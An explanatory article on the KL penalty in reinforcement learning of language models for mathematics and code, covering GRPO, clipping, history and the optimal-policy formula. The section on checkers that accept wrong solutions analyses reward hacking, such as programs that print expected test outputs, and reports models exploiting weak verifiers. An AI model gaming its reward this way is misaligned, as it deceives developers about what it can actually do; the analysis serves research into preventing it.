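# Is a KL penalty needed when language models are trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics and code?

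## How the training works and where the KL penalty came from

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a scoring rule assigns it a number, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more probable. Developers of large language models use it late in training, once a model can already predict text, to teach it to follow instructions, solve problems or write working code. They have usually subtracted from the score a penalty that grows as the model moves away from a frozen copy of itself. It is called a KL penalty because they measure that movement with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a statistical measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

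The KL penalty became standard when the score came from a second neural network, which was fitted to human judgements and unreliable on text unlike its training data. In mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer instead. Since 2025, many developers have trained on checked answers without a penalty, while others keep a small one. Whether developers lose anything by dropping the penalty depends on what it does in each training step.

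### One training step

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, called a *policy* and written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ is the network's adjustable weights.

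Suppose the prompt is to add the whole numbers from 1 to 20. The policy generates four responses, each with working and a final answer, and the final answers are 210, 190, 200 and 231. A *verifier*, here a short program that compares each final answer with the known one, gives the first response a reward of 1 and the other three 0. For a programming problem, the verifier would run unit tests. This kind of training is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

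The procedure now needs to know which responses did better than this policy usually does on this problem. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, uses the average of the group as the yardstick. Each response receives an *advantage*:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $r_i$ is the response's own reward, and $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the rewards in its group. With rewards 1, 0, 0, 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the correct response gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. (The survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) first states the idea without dividing by the standard deviation, which would give +0.75 and −0.25.) The procedure then changes the weights slightly to make tokens with positive advantage more likely and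 tokens with negative advantage less likely. Next, it samples responses to new problems.

Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so a pointless detour in the correct solution gains probability along with the steps that mattered, and nineteen correct additions lose probability along with the one mistake that follows them. Such errors tend to average out only over many groups.

GRPO is a variant of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual method for this work before GRPO. PPO trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the eventual reward from each point in a response, and uses those predictions as a baseline. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, so it doesn't need the second network or the memory it takes up.

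### What the KL divergence measures

For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outcomes, the KL divergence from $P$ to $Q$ is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Take a vocabulary of two tokens, A and B. The *reference model*, the frozen copy, gives each a probability of 0.5. After some training the policy gives A 0.9 and B 0.1. The divergence from policy to reference is then

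$$0.9\,\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\,\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} = 0.529 - 0.161 = 0.368$$

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If the two distributions are identical the result is zero, and otherwise it is positive. It isn't a distance in the ordinary sense, because swapping the two distributions changes the answer: from reference to policy the same pair gives 0.511.

The penalty uses the first direction, from policy to reference, which weights each term by the policy's own probability. The divergence is therefore large when the policy often produces something to which the reference model gives a very low probability. It is much smaller when the policy only stops producing some of the reference model's alternatives. For example, a policy that always writes a token to which the reference gave probability 0.5 has a divergence of only 0.69 nats at that position. If the reference gave that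 token probability 0.001, the divergence is 6.9 nats.

Real models have too many possible responses to sum over them all. Nathan Lambert explains in *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training that the sum is an average over the policy's own samples, so it is enough to run both models over the sampled tokens and compare the log-probabilities. This estimate has several formulas, and the choice among them matters.

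### The objective, and two restraints that are easy to confuse

With the penalty included, training tries to maximise

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\right)$$

averaged over prompts $x$, with responses $y$ drawn from the policy. In words, this is expected reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence from policy to reference. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the exchange rate between the two. If token A is the right answer in the two-token example, the trained policy earns an expected reward of 0.9. A $\beta$ of 0.04 takes off 0.015. A $\beta$ of 1 takes off 0.37 and leaves 0.53, hardly more than the 0.5 that the reference model earns with no training at all. Setting $\beta = 0$ removes the penalty.

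GRPO divides the reward by its standard deviation within the group but does not scale the penalty, so the strength of the penalty relative to the reward varies between problems, even with $\beta$ fixed. The division multiplies the reward signal by 2.3 when one response in four is correct, and by 4.1 when one in sixteen is. When all the responses are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the group mean and no response has any advantage. Only the penalty can then change the weights, and it moves them back towards the reference model. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) describes a recipe that omits the penalty and filters out such groups.

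PPO and GRPO contain another restraint, called *clipping*, and people often run it together with the KL penalty because both keep a policy "close" to something. There are three sets of weights in play. One is the current policy. Another is the reference model, frozen for a long time and perhaps for the whole run. The last is the *old policy*, the snapshot that generated the current batch of responses. Clipping works on the ratio $\rho$ between the probability of a token under the current policy and its probability under the old one, and replaces the plain product $\rho A$ with

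$$\min\left(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\right)$$

Say $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, and a token in the correct response had probability 0.10 when the policy sampled it. As the update raises that probability, the objective rises too, until the probability reaches 0.12. Past that point the clipped term is constant and the token exerts no further push. In a wrong response the push downward stops at 0.08. (This is not a hard wall. All tokens share the same weights, so updates for other tokens can still carry this one past its limit.)

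The next batch has a new snapshot, so clipping now measures the change from 0.12. Clipping limits only how far the policy can move on one batch, so a token that used its full allowance in ten successive batches would go from a probability of 0.10 to 0.62. The KL penalty discourages this cumulative movement, however small the steps, because it compares each policy with the same reference. If we group all the other tokens together, the divergence is about 0.002 nats after the first batch and about 0.8 after the tenth.

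Clipping and the KL penalty are therefore not interchangeable. Clipping has no effect on the first update after sampling, because the current and old policies are still the same and every ratio equals 1. The DeepSeekMath run made exactly one update per round of sampling, so clipping can have had almost no effect, and the KL penalty restrained the policy instead.

### From melodies to human preferences

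The technique predates large language models. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) borrowed it from a branch of control theory in which an agent maximises reward while staying near a prior policy. They started with a small recurrent network that had learned to write melodies from 30,000 songs, but 63% of its notes fell in stretches of excessive repetition. They turned rules of music theory into a reward and trained the network on it, keeping a fixed copy of the original network as the prior. Their objective was expected reward divided by a constant $c$, minus the KL divergence to the copy, which is equivalent to the objective above with $c$ in place of $\beta$. After this training, the share of notes in repetitive stretches fell to nearly zero.

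They also trained a network on the rules alone. It satisfied the rules but lost what it had learned from the songs. Its melodies drifted until the original model gave each note an average probability of roughly 0.026, about the same as choosing at random among the 38 possible actions.

None of these experiments used a learned reward model. Python-style rules computed the reward, much as a verifier does now, and the researchers added the KL penalty because the rules were incomplete. The gaps were more obvious in a second experiment, on strings that encode molecules, where the researchers found that the model could collect reward by repeating "N" or writing a long run of carbon atoms. They then added penalties for those strings to the reward function. So the common account, that learned rewards need a KL penalty and checked rewards do not, fits the later history better than the beginning.

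The later history starts with *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), in which Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-2. They showed people four candidate texts at a time, asked which was best, and trained a *reward model* to predict the choices. They then trained the policy using the reward model's scores. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. They subtracted from each score $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for the text and the original model's. On average, this penalty equals $\beta$ times the KL divergence.

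Ziegler and colleagues gave several purposes for the KL term. It kept the policy within the range where the reward model was valid, since the reward model had been trained on only certain kinds of text and its scores were unreliable elsewhere. It acted as an entropy bonus, rewarding the policy for staying varied. In the style tasks it was also part of the task definition, because the human judges rated style and the researchers relied on the KL term to keep the text coherent and on topic. They wrote that optimising even a known sentiment score without the constraint would lead to incoherent text. In their experiments, a policy allowed to move further from the original model earned more reward but produced less natural samples.

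Their values of $\beta$ were 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts. With a fixed $\beta$, runs that differed only in the random seed ended at quite different KL divergences. For the style tasks they therefore set a target divergence, 6 nats for descriptive writing and 10 for positive sentiment, and let a controller adjust $\beta$ to hold it. The continuations were at most 24 tokens long. If a policy shifted as much at each of 24 positions as in the two-token example, the divergence would be 8.8 nats, so these targets left the policies room to change a good deal.

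A year later, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) kept the KL penalty but used much larger models. They wrote that the penalty was meant to keep the outputs varied and close to those the reward model had trained on. They no longer gave coherence as a reason for it. They started from a model already fine-tuned to write summaries, and the judges now rated each summary as a whole.

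### From preferences to checked answers

DeepSeekMath brought the penalty into mathematics. It describes the per-token KL penalty as the standard way to reduce over-optimisation of the reward model, in which the score keeps rising but real quality does not. For a model with 7 billion parameters, it set $\beta$ to 0.04 and sampled 64 responses per question. Accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7%. The reward in this run was still a learned model's score, although GRPO later became known as the method for verifiable rewards. The reward model was trained on rule-based judgements of whether answers were correct, and the policy was trained on the reward model's scores. The policy could therefore still exploit the reward model's errors, so the original argument for the penalty applied in full.

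*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) dropped the learned reward model for reasoning tasks because DeepSeek's researchers had seen policies exploit such models in large-scale training. For mathematics, the reward was 1 if the final answer matched the known one and 0 if not, with a further reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. The researchers still kept the KL penalty, with a $\beta$ of 0.001 and 16 responses per question. That $\beta$ is a fortieth of the DeepSeekMath value, but the two runs also differ in model, reward and response length, so the smaller value is not a tested correction of the larger. Responses were limited to 1,024 tokens in the earlier run, and to 32,768 and later 65,536 in the training of R1-Zero, the version that learned by reinforcement learning alone.

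The researchers also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, or 26 such intervals, and the measured divergence went back to zero at the start of each one. The penalty therefore slows drift within an interval but does not limit how far the policy ends up from its starting point. DeepSeekMath had done something similar when it retrained its reward model between rounds. *DeepSeek-R1* gives a different reason for the resets, one that does not involve the accuracy of a reward model. It says that the policy may diverge a long way from the first reference over thousands of steps, and that the resets balance room for exploration against stability.

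Clipping was also loose in the first reinforcement-learning stage of the main R1 model, where $\varepsilon$ was 10. A token's probability could rise to eleven times its previous value before clipping stopped further increases. The lower limit, $1-\varepsilon$, was −9, which had no effect because a ratio of probabilities can't be negative. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that smaller values of $\varepsilon$ cut off the learning signal from many tokens and hurt performance, while larger values could make training unstable.

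Because $\beta$ was already this small and the reference model moved every 400 steps, removing the KL term was a small further change. *Reasoning Curriculum* omits it "to encourage exploration". *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models to use tools on mathematics problems scored by a rule-based verifier, also omits it.

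## What the penalty changes in the ideal solution

We can check whether removing such a small penalty matters by comparing where perfect training would end up with and without it. With the penalty, there is exactly one best policy, and a short formula gives it.

### The best policy under the penalty

Take a single prompt, and suppose that training could set the probability of every response freely. At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one response to another can't raise the objective, so an extra sliver of probability must be worth the same on every response. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) finds that worth by differentiating the objective with respect to $\pi(y)$:

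$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) = \text{constant}$$

Rearranging gives $\log \pi(y) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + r(y)/\beta$ plus another constant. Taking exponentials, and choosing the constant so that the probabilities sum to 1, gives the optimum:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\,e^{r(y')/\beta}$$

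In words: start from the reference model's probability for each response, multiply it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescale everything to sum to 1.

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves that no other policy does as well, by rewriting the objective as

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The policy affects only the second term, which is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and negative otherwise. Any other policy's objective value is therefore below the maximum by exactly $\beta$ times its divergence from $\pi^*$. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces this result to work in control theory by Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007), and notes that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

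### Rewards of 0 or 1

With a verifier that gives 1 or 0, every correct response gets the same factor, $e^{1/\beta}$, and every wrong one gets a factor of 1. If the reference model solves the problem with probability $p$, the optimum solves it with probability

$$p^* = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{1 - p + p\,e^{1/\beta}}$$

At $\beta = 0.1$ the factor is about 22,000. If the reference model solves a problem once in a thousand tries, correct responses have a weight of 0.001 × 22,000, or 22, against 0.999 for wrong ones, and the optimum succeeds about 96% of the time. If the reference model succeeds once in a million tries, correct responses have a weight of 0.022, and the optimum succeeds about 2% of the time.

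The two results differ because always answering correctly requires a larger departure from the reference model on the harder problem. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows that the always-correct policy closest to the reference model keeps that model's correct responses and discards the rest. Its KL divergence from the reference model is $-\ln p$ nats for the whole response, regardless of length, where $p$ is the reference model's probability of answering correctly. For the one-in-a-thousand problem, the divergence is 6.9 nats, so a $\beta$ of 0.1 gives a penalty of 0.69, which is less than the reward of 1 for a correct response. For the one-in-a-million problem, the divergence is 13.8 nats and the penalty would be 1.38, which exceeds the maximum reward.

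When the reference model's success rate $p$ is $e^{-1/\beta}$, the optimal policy succeeds about half the time. The penalty hardly lowers success unless $p$ is near or below that value.

| $\beta$ | Threshold $e^{-1/\beta}$ | Optimum if $p$ = 25% | if $p$ = 0.1% | if $p$ = 0.0001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 48% | 0.3% | 0.0003% |
| 0.1 | 0.0045% | 99.99% | 96% | 2% |
| 0.04 | about 1 in 70 billion | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
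| 0.001 | about 1 in 10⁴³⁴ | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

The last two rows use the coefficients from *DeepSeekMath* and *DeepSeek-R1*. At those values, the policy in this idealised setting can still solve any problem that the reference model could ever be observed to solve. Dropping such a small penalty should therefore not raise the ceiling on accuracy, and any gain would have to come from a change in the path that training takes.

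The $\beta$ needed to reach a given success rate also depends on how often the reference model already succeeds. Dymetman calculates that, to reach 90% success, $\beta$ should be 0.23 if the reference model succeeds 10% of the time, 0.45 if it succeeds half the time, and infinite if it already succeeds 90% of the time. Dymetman suggests choosing a target success rate and working out $\beta$ from it. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) also states that fixing the success rate and finding the distribution closest to the reference model leads to the same family of solutions as fixing $\beta$.

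Replacing the reference model during training loosens the limit further. The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by $e^{1/\beta}$. If that policy becomes the new reference, the next optimum multiplies the odds by the same factor again. At $\beta = 0.1$, the chance of solving the one-in-a-million problem rises to 2% in the first interval and 99.8% in the second. If training reached the optimum every time, $n$ intervals would have the same effect as one interval with $\beta$ divided by $n$. R1-Zero's training had 26 intervals.

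### Which correct responses the policy gives

The formula determines the ratio between different correct methods as well as the success rate. In the earlier problem of adding the numbers from 1 to 20, suppose the reference model pairs the numbers off correctly in 20% of its responses, adds them in order correctly in 5%, and gets the answer wrong in 75%. Both correct methods earn a reward of 1, so the formula multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. At $\beta = 0.1$ the optimum pairs the numbers in 80% of responses and adds them in order in 20%, which is the same 4 to 1 ratio as in the reference model.

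GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, give the general rule for any two responses:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

When the rewards are equal, the last term vanishes and $\beta$ drops out, so changing the penalty's strength can't change the balance between two correct methods in the ideal solution. Whether this counts as keeping variety depends on the reference model. Dymetman treats it as desirable because it preserves as much of the original distribution as perfect accuracy allows. GX-Chen and colleagues instead stress that if the reference model heavily favours one correct solution, the optimum will too, and a rare correct solution stays rare relative to the favoured one.

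At $\beta = 0$ this rule no longer applies. A policy that always pairs the numbers, a policy that always adds them in order, and any mixture of the two all have an expected reward of 1. Expected reward gives no basis for choosing among them, as Dymetman points out, so the policy that training produces depends on the path the optimiser takes.

A small calculation shows how much the optimiser matters. It treats the three kinds of response as three single responses, each with its own adjustable score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training follows the exact gradient of expected reward, with no penalty. The score of each correct response rises in proportion to its current probability, so at the start the score for pairing rises four times as fast as the score for adding in order. By the time the policy is 99% accurate, the ratio between their probabilities has widened from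 4 to 1 to about 51 to 1. An update rule that multiplied every probability by a factor that depended only on its reward would reach the same accuracy and leave the ratio at 4 to 1.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure towards a single outcome to the expected-reward objective, and describes the KL term as a counterweight that needs careful tuning. The multiplicative rule suggests that the objective alone does not explain this narrowing, since the same objective with a different update rule need not produce it. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) derives a bound, which it calls an implicit leash, on how far one on-policy update moves the policy, but many small updates can still lead to any of the tied solutions.

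A positive $\beta$ breaks the tie, though sometimes very weakly. If two policies are always correct, but one keeps the reference model's 4-to-1 ratio and the other has a ratio of 51 to 1, the second has an extra divergence of about 0.15 nats. This lowers its penalized reward by 0.015 at $\beta = 0.1$, but by only 0.00015 at $\beta = 0.001$, about as much as a drop in accuracy of 0.015 percentage points. The ideal solution is the same mixture at both values, but at $\beta = 0.001$ the pull towards it is so weak that noise in the gradient could easily swamp it. So the formula alone can't predict the loss of variety that researchers have measured in trained models.

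### When the checker accepts a wrong solution

So far, every response with a reward of 1 has been correct. Now suppose the verifier also accepts an exploit, such as a program that prints the expected test outputs without computing them. The factor in the formula depends on the reward, not on what the designer intended, so an exploit with a reward of 1 gets the same factor of 22,000 as a correct solution.

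Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the reference model solves a problem honestly in 10% of responses and uses an exploit in 0.1%. The weights are 2,200 for honest solutions, 22 for the exploit and 0.9 for everything else, so the exploit makes up about 1% of the optimum and honest solutions make up nearly all the rest. The exploit is still ten times as common as in the reference model, because accepted responses of both kinds have replaced rejected ones. At $\beta = 0$, however, a policy that always used the exploit would also be optimal, since the verifier would accept every response.

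If the problem is harder, the reference model might solve it honestly in only 0.0001% of responses and still exploit the verifier in 0.1%. In the optimum, about 96% of responses then use the exploit, 0.1% are honest solutions, and the verifier rejects the remaining 4% or so. The optimum again preserves the reference model's ratio of a thousand exploits to each honest solution.

On the hard problem, raising $\beta$ suppresses honest solutions as well as the exploit. At $\beta = 0.3$, the exploit's share of the optimal policy's output falls to about 3%, but the share of honest solutions falls to 0.003%, and the policy has learned almost nothing. Honest success on the easier problem also drops, from 99% to 75%.

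The penalty can therefore protect against an exploit in two situations. In the first, the reference model already finds honest solutions much more often than the exploit, and the penalty keeps honest solutions more common in the policy's responses. In the second, the exploit's probability under the reference model is below the threshold $e^{-1/\beta}$. For example, suppose the reference model can't solve a problem honestly and produces an exploit once in ten million responses. The exploit makes up only 0.2% of the optimal policy's responses at $\beta = 0.1$, but over 99.9% at $\beta = 0.04$. The coefficients common in mathematics and code are thus too small to give this second kind of protection, and the first kind is weakest on hard problems, where honest solutions are scarce.

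Partial credit makes exploits a bigger problem. Suppose the reward is the share of unit tests passed, the honest solutions to the easier problem pass half of them, and the exploit passes all. Suppose also that the reference model produces honest solutions 100 times as often as the exploit. Under the rule that GX-Chen and colleagues give, the exploit becomes more likely than the honest solutions once $\beta$ falls below 0.109. At $\beta = 0.1$, it has 58% of the probability in the optimal policy. At $\beta = 0.001$, a reward difference of only 0.1 multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-reward answer by about 10⁴³, which would outweigh almost any preference in the reference model. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) cites an experiment in which models exploited checkable constraints when the penalty was weak.

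### Where real training departs from the formula

Training stops long before the optimum. Mroueh used GRPO with $\beta = 0.1$ to train a model with half a billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. In one pass through the training data, the model's success rate rose from 21% to 37.5%, averaged over 1,319 test questions with 50 samples each. According to the formula, the optimal success rate is above 99% for any question that the reference model solved even once in 50 tries. The shortfall doesn't contradict the theory, because the run was short and the model had not trained on the test questions. But it does show that the optimum may be a poor guide to how a model performs at the end of an actual run.

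The derivation also treats each prompt as a separate problem and lets every probability vary freely. A real model uses the same weights for all prompts, so a habit that raises reward on one problem can spread to another where the formula would allow little of it. Dymetman uses an example small enough to compute exactly to show how much limits on the policy can matter. The responses are sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and the verifier accepts the nine of 27 sequences whose first and last tokens match. But the policy's only input is the previous token, so it has no access to the first token when it generates the third.

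When the probabilities can be set freely, a smaller $\beta$ brings the optimum closer to the reference model's own mixture of the nine sequences. The restricted policy moved away from that mixture instead. At $\beta = 0.2$ it put 97% of its probability on three sequences, each a single token repeated, although the ideal mixture gives about 49% to the other six. At $\beta = 0.1$ it put 97% on just one of the three. This policy can reliably repeat one token, and at small $\beta$ a gain in accuracy outweighs any loss of variety. Language models, unlike this policy, can condition on all the earlier tokens, so the example shows that the mechanism is possible but not how strong it is in practice. Dymetman calls the general argument a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee.

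GRPO changes the objective itself when it divides rewards by the group's standard deviation. Mroueh works out the consequences for 0/1 rewards, leaving out clipping and assuming that each round of training finds the exact optimum for the advantages that the previous policy produced. If that previous policy succeeded with probability $p_{n-1}$, the next one succeeds with probability

$$p_n = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{1-p_{\text{ref}}}{p_{\text{ref}}}\exp\left(-\dfrac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p_{n-1}(1-p_{n-1})+\varepsilon}}\right)}$$

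Here $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, not the clipping limit. This is the earlier formula with $\beta$ multiplied by the standard deviation of the reward. For a 0/1 reward that standard deviation is at most 0.5, so dividing by it at least halves the effective $\beta$ when $\varepsilon$ is negligible. For the one-in-a-million problem at a nominal $\beta$ of 0.1, the success rate can settle only at 99.8% or higher, compared with 2% under the unscaled objective.

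Mroueh proves that, for any $\beta$, every such resting point is higher than the reference model's success rate, provided that model succeeds sometimes but not always. But the success rate may not settle at a resting point. With $\beta = 5$ and a reference model that succeeds once in a thousand tries, the formula raises the success rate to 35% in the first round and drops it to 0.15% in the second. This happens because successes get a large boost while they are rare, and the boost shrinks as soon as they become common. The success rates on some questions in the GSM8K run also rose and fell during training.

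These results assume that the procedure uses the exact success rate. In practice it estimates that rate from a group of samples. If a correct solution has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each sample, only about one in 62,500 groups of 16 would contain one. In the other groups every response fails, so there is no correct response to amplify. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, make the general point that these methods can't progress on problems for which nobody can produce a correct answer to learn from. Mroueh likewise found that success rates barely changed on questions where the reference model's measured success rate was zero.

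Davis and Recht also show that, without a penalty, plain policy-gradient training maximises the average success rate $p$, while the division in GRPO makes it approximately maximise the average of $\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. Both averages are highest when every answer is correct, so a sufficiently flexible model has the same ideal success rate under either. The division changes the ideal solution only when the objective also contains a penalty to weigh against the reward.

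GRPO's usual penalty behaves differently from the divergence it estimates. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, note that its gradients are biased, so training does not optimise the stated objective. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, find that once training has settled, the penalty acts essentially like the divergence in the opposite direction, from reference to policy, so the exponential formula no longer holds. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the optimum for that direction. With plain 0/1 rewards and $\beta = 0.1$, their formula gives a success rate of about 90% for both the one-in-a-thousand and the one-in-a-million problem, where the exponential formula gives 96% and 2%. The optimum still preserves the reference model's odds among equally rewarded responses, so on the hard problem with the faulty checker, nearly all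 of that 90% would come from the exploit.

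## The case for dropping the penalty, and the experiments that removed it

Lowering $\beta$ from 0.001 to zero hardly changes the ideal solution, so the case for dropping such a small penalty depends on its effect on training and the resources it uses. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argued that the original reason for the penalty no longer applies when a program checks the answers. *DAPO* (ByteDance and Tsinghua University, 2025) argued that long reasoning takes the model far from its starting point anyway. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) removed the penalty in an experiment and reported better results. All three groups trained models from Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 family and scored the answers with a program.

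### The argument from rule-based rewards

Liu and colleagues begin with the usual reason for the penalty in RLHF, which is to keep the policy near the kind of text the reward model can score reliably.

A program that compares final answers has no such limited range, because it scores the same answer identically however strange the working is. Liu and colleagues conclude that rule-based verifiers eliminate "the concerns of distributional shift", and they set $\beta = 0$ throughout.

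The argument about unfamiliar text answers one worry well, but the penalty has also served other purposes. Ziegler and colleagues also relied on it for variety and coherence, and Jaques and colleagues used it with a rule-based reward because their rules were incomplete. A program that checks only the final answer also leaves out a great deal, including whether a person can read the working and whether the model can still use more than one method.

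Even for mathematics and code, the argument for dropping the penalty depends on an accurate verifier. A fixed rule does not get worse as the policy changes, but it may have flaws from the start, and the policy can learn to exploit them. Several teams that dropped the penalty worked to remove such flaws. The DAPO team had a language model rewrite questions so that every answer was a whole number, because programs that parse formulas make mistakes. If the original answer had the form $(a+\sqrt{b})/c$, the new question asked for $a+b+c$. Hu and colleagues left out multiple-choice questions and proofs, which their program could not score reliably.

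In *Aryabhata 2*, Rastogi, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained a model for Indian entrance examinations and found wrong answers in their own answer keys. They had a larger model attempt each question up to 21 times and discarded the question if no attempt matched the key. This removed about 8% of the questions that remained after earlier cleaning.

### The argument from distance

DAPO drops the penalty for a different reason. It argues that RLHF aims to adjust a model's behaviour without taking it far from where it began. But a model that learns to reason at length can end up a long way from its starting point, so "this restriction is not necessary". DAPO's training run allowed responses of up to 20,480 tokens and raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B from near zero to 50% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from a competition for strong high-school students.

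A penalty on distance lowers the objective if the policy moves far from the reference model. That doesn't mean the penalty does harm, because the model may not need to move that far to answer correctly. By Dymetman's formula, a policy can solve a problem every time with a divergence of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the reference model solves it. For a problem that the reference model solves 8% of the time, that is only 2.5 nats over the whole response.

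Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, measured where a model trained with DAPO, and so without a penalty, had moved. They took its responses to AIME 2024 and ran both the trained model and the original Qwen2.5-32B over them. At each position they compared the two models' probabilities for the next token, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far each distribution is from the average of the two:

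$$D_{\text{JS}}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

It runs from 0 to 0.69 and doesn't depend on which distribution comes first. It was close to zero at more than 83% of positions.

They then tested whether the remaining positions accounted for the gain in accuracy. They had the original model write the responses, but drew the token from the trained model wherever the two models' predictions differed by more than a set threshold. The original model alone solved 8.2% of the problems. With an average of 280 tokens changed per response, or 7.8% of all tokens, accuracy rose above 44%, about the level of the trained model. In the reverse test, the trained model wrote the responses and the original model supplied an average of 173 tokens per response, which reduced accuracy from 44.8% to below 8.5%.

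This supports DAPO's argument better than the evidence the DAPO paper offers. The KL penalty is close to zero where the two models agree, so nearly all of it falls on the small share of positions where they differ. Those positions also account for the gain in accuracy, so the penalty opposes the reward on the same tokens.

The size of the penalty depends on $\beta$. Meng and colleagues count a Jensen–Shannon divergence above 0.1 as high. The shift in the earlier two-token example was almost exactly that large, and its KL divergence was 0.37 nats. If the policy shifts that much at 280 positions, the KL divergence over the whole response is about 103 nats. With the coefficient of 0.04 from *DeepSeekMath*, the penalty would be 4.1. DAPO gives a correct answer a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1, so the penalty would be about twice the difference between the two rewards. With the coefficient of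 0.001 from *DeepSeek-R1*, it would be 0.10.

The argument is therefore strong against the older coefficient but weak against the newer one, especially because DeepSeek combined the newer one with resets of the reference model.

The rough figure of 103 nats is about forty times the 2.5 nats that the ideal policy would need on a problem with an 8% success rate. Perhaps much of the movement was unnecessary, and a penalty could have prevented it without reducing accuracy. Or perhaps the network couldn't have learned the same skill with less movement. Only an experiment can show which is true, and *DAPO* doesn't include one. It lists the accuracy after each change to the method, from 30% for plain GRPO to 50% for the full recipe, but it doesn't list the accuracy after removing the penalty.

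The changed tokens were mostly already plausible under the original model. At positions with a high divergence, the trained model's first choice was among the original model's top three more than 80% of the time. Only about 5% of these first choices had a probability below 1% in the original model. The penalty is therefore lower than if training had favoured tokens that the original model almost never produced.

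Meng and colleagues ran the same measurement on a model from SimpleRL, a recipe with tighter constraints, and found almost no change at more than 98% of positions. The KL penalty may not explain the difference from DAPO, because the two recipes also differ in their data and clipping. DAPO raises the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28 so that unlikely tokens can gain probability faster. When Meng and colleagues compared those two limits on a smaller model trained with the same data, the tighter limit alone made the changes sparser.

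### What the reference model costs

Liu et al. and Hu et al. also argue for dropping the penalty because it requires keeping a second model in memory and running it on every response. Storing a model with 32 billion parameters at two bytes each takes 64 gigabytes.

That is a lot of memory for a small laboratory, but a modest addition to what training already uses. A common setup keeps about 16 bytes per parameter for the policy, because the optimiser needs gradients, running averages and a more precise copy of the weights. The reference model needs only two bytes per parameter, so it adds about an eighth.

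The time saved by dropping the penalty is also limited. Han, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Aligned Reward*, timed 200 steps of GRPO on a 4-billion-parameter model. Generating responses took 33.0 GPU-hours and updating the weights took 15.1, for a total of 48.1. The penalty requires running a reference model over the finished responses, which takes roughly a third of the computation of a full update on the same text. The reference model therefore accounts for at most about a tenth of the total.

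Rastogi and colleagues dropped the penalty only to save memory. Their two GPUs could not fit both a policy and a reference model alongside everything else. But they trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, here 0.15% of the total. Switching off the added weights gives back the starting model. A team that uses LoRA can therefore compute the penalty without storing a second copy of the model, though this takes one more pass over each response.

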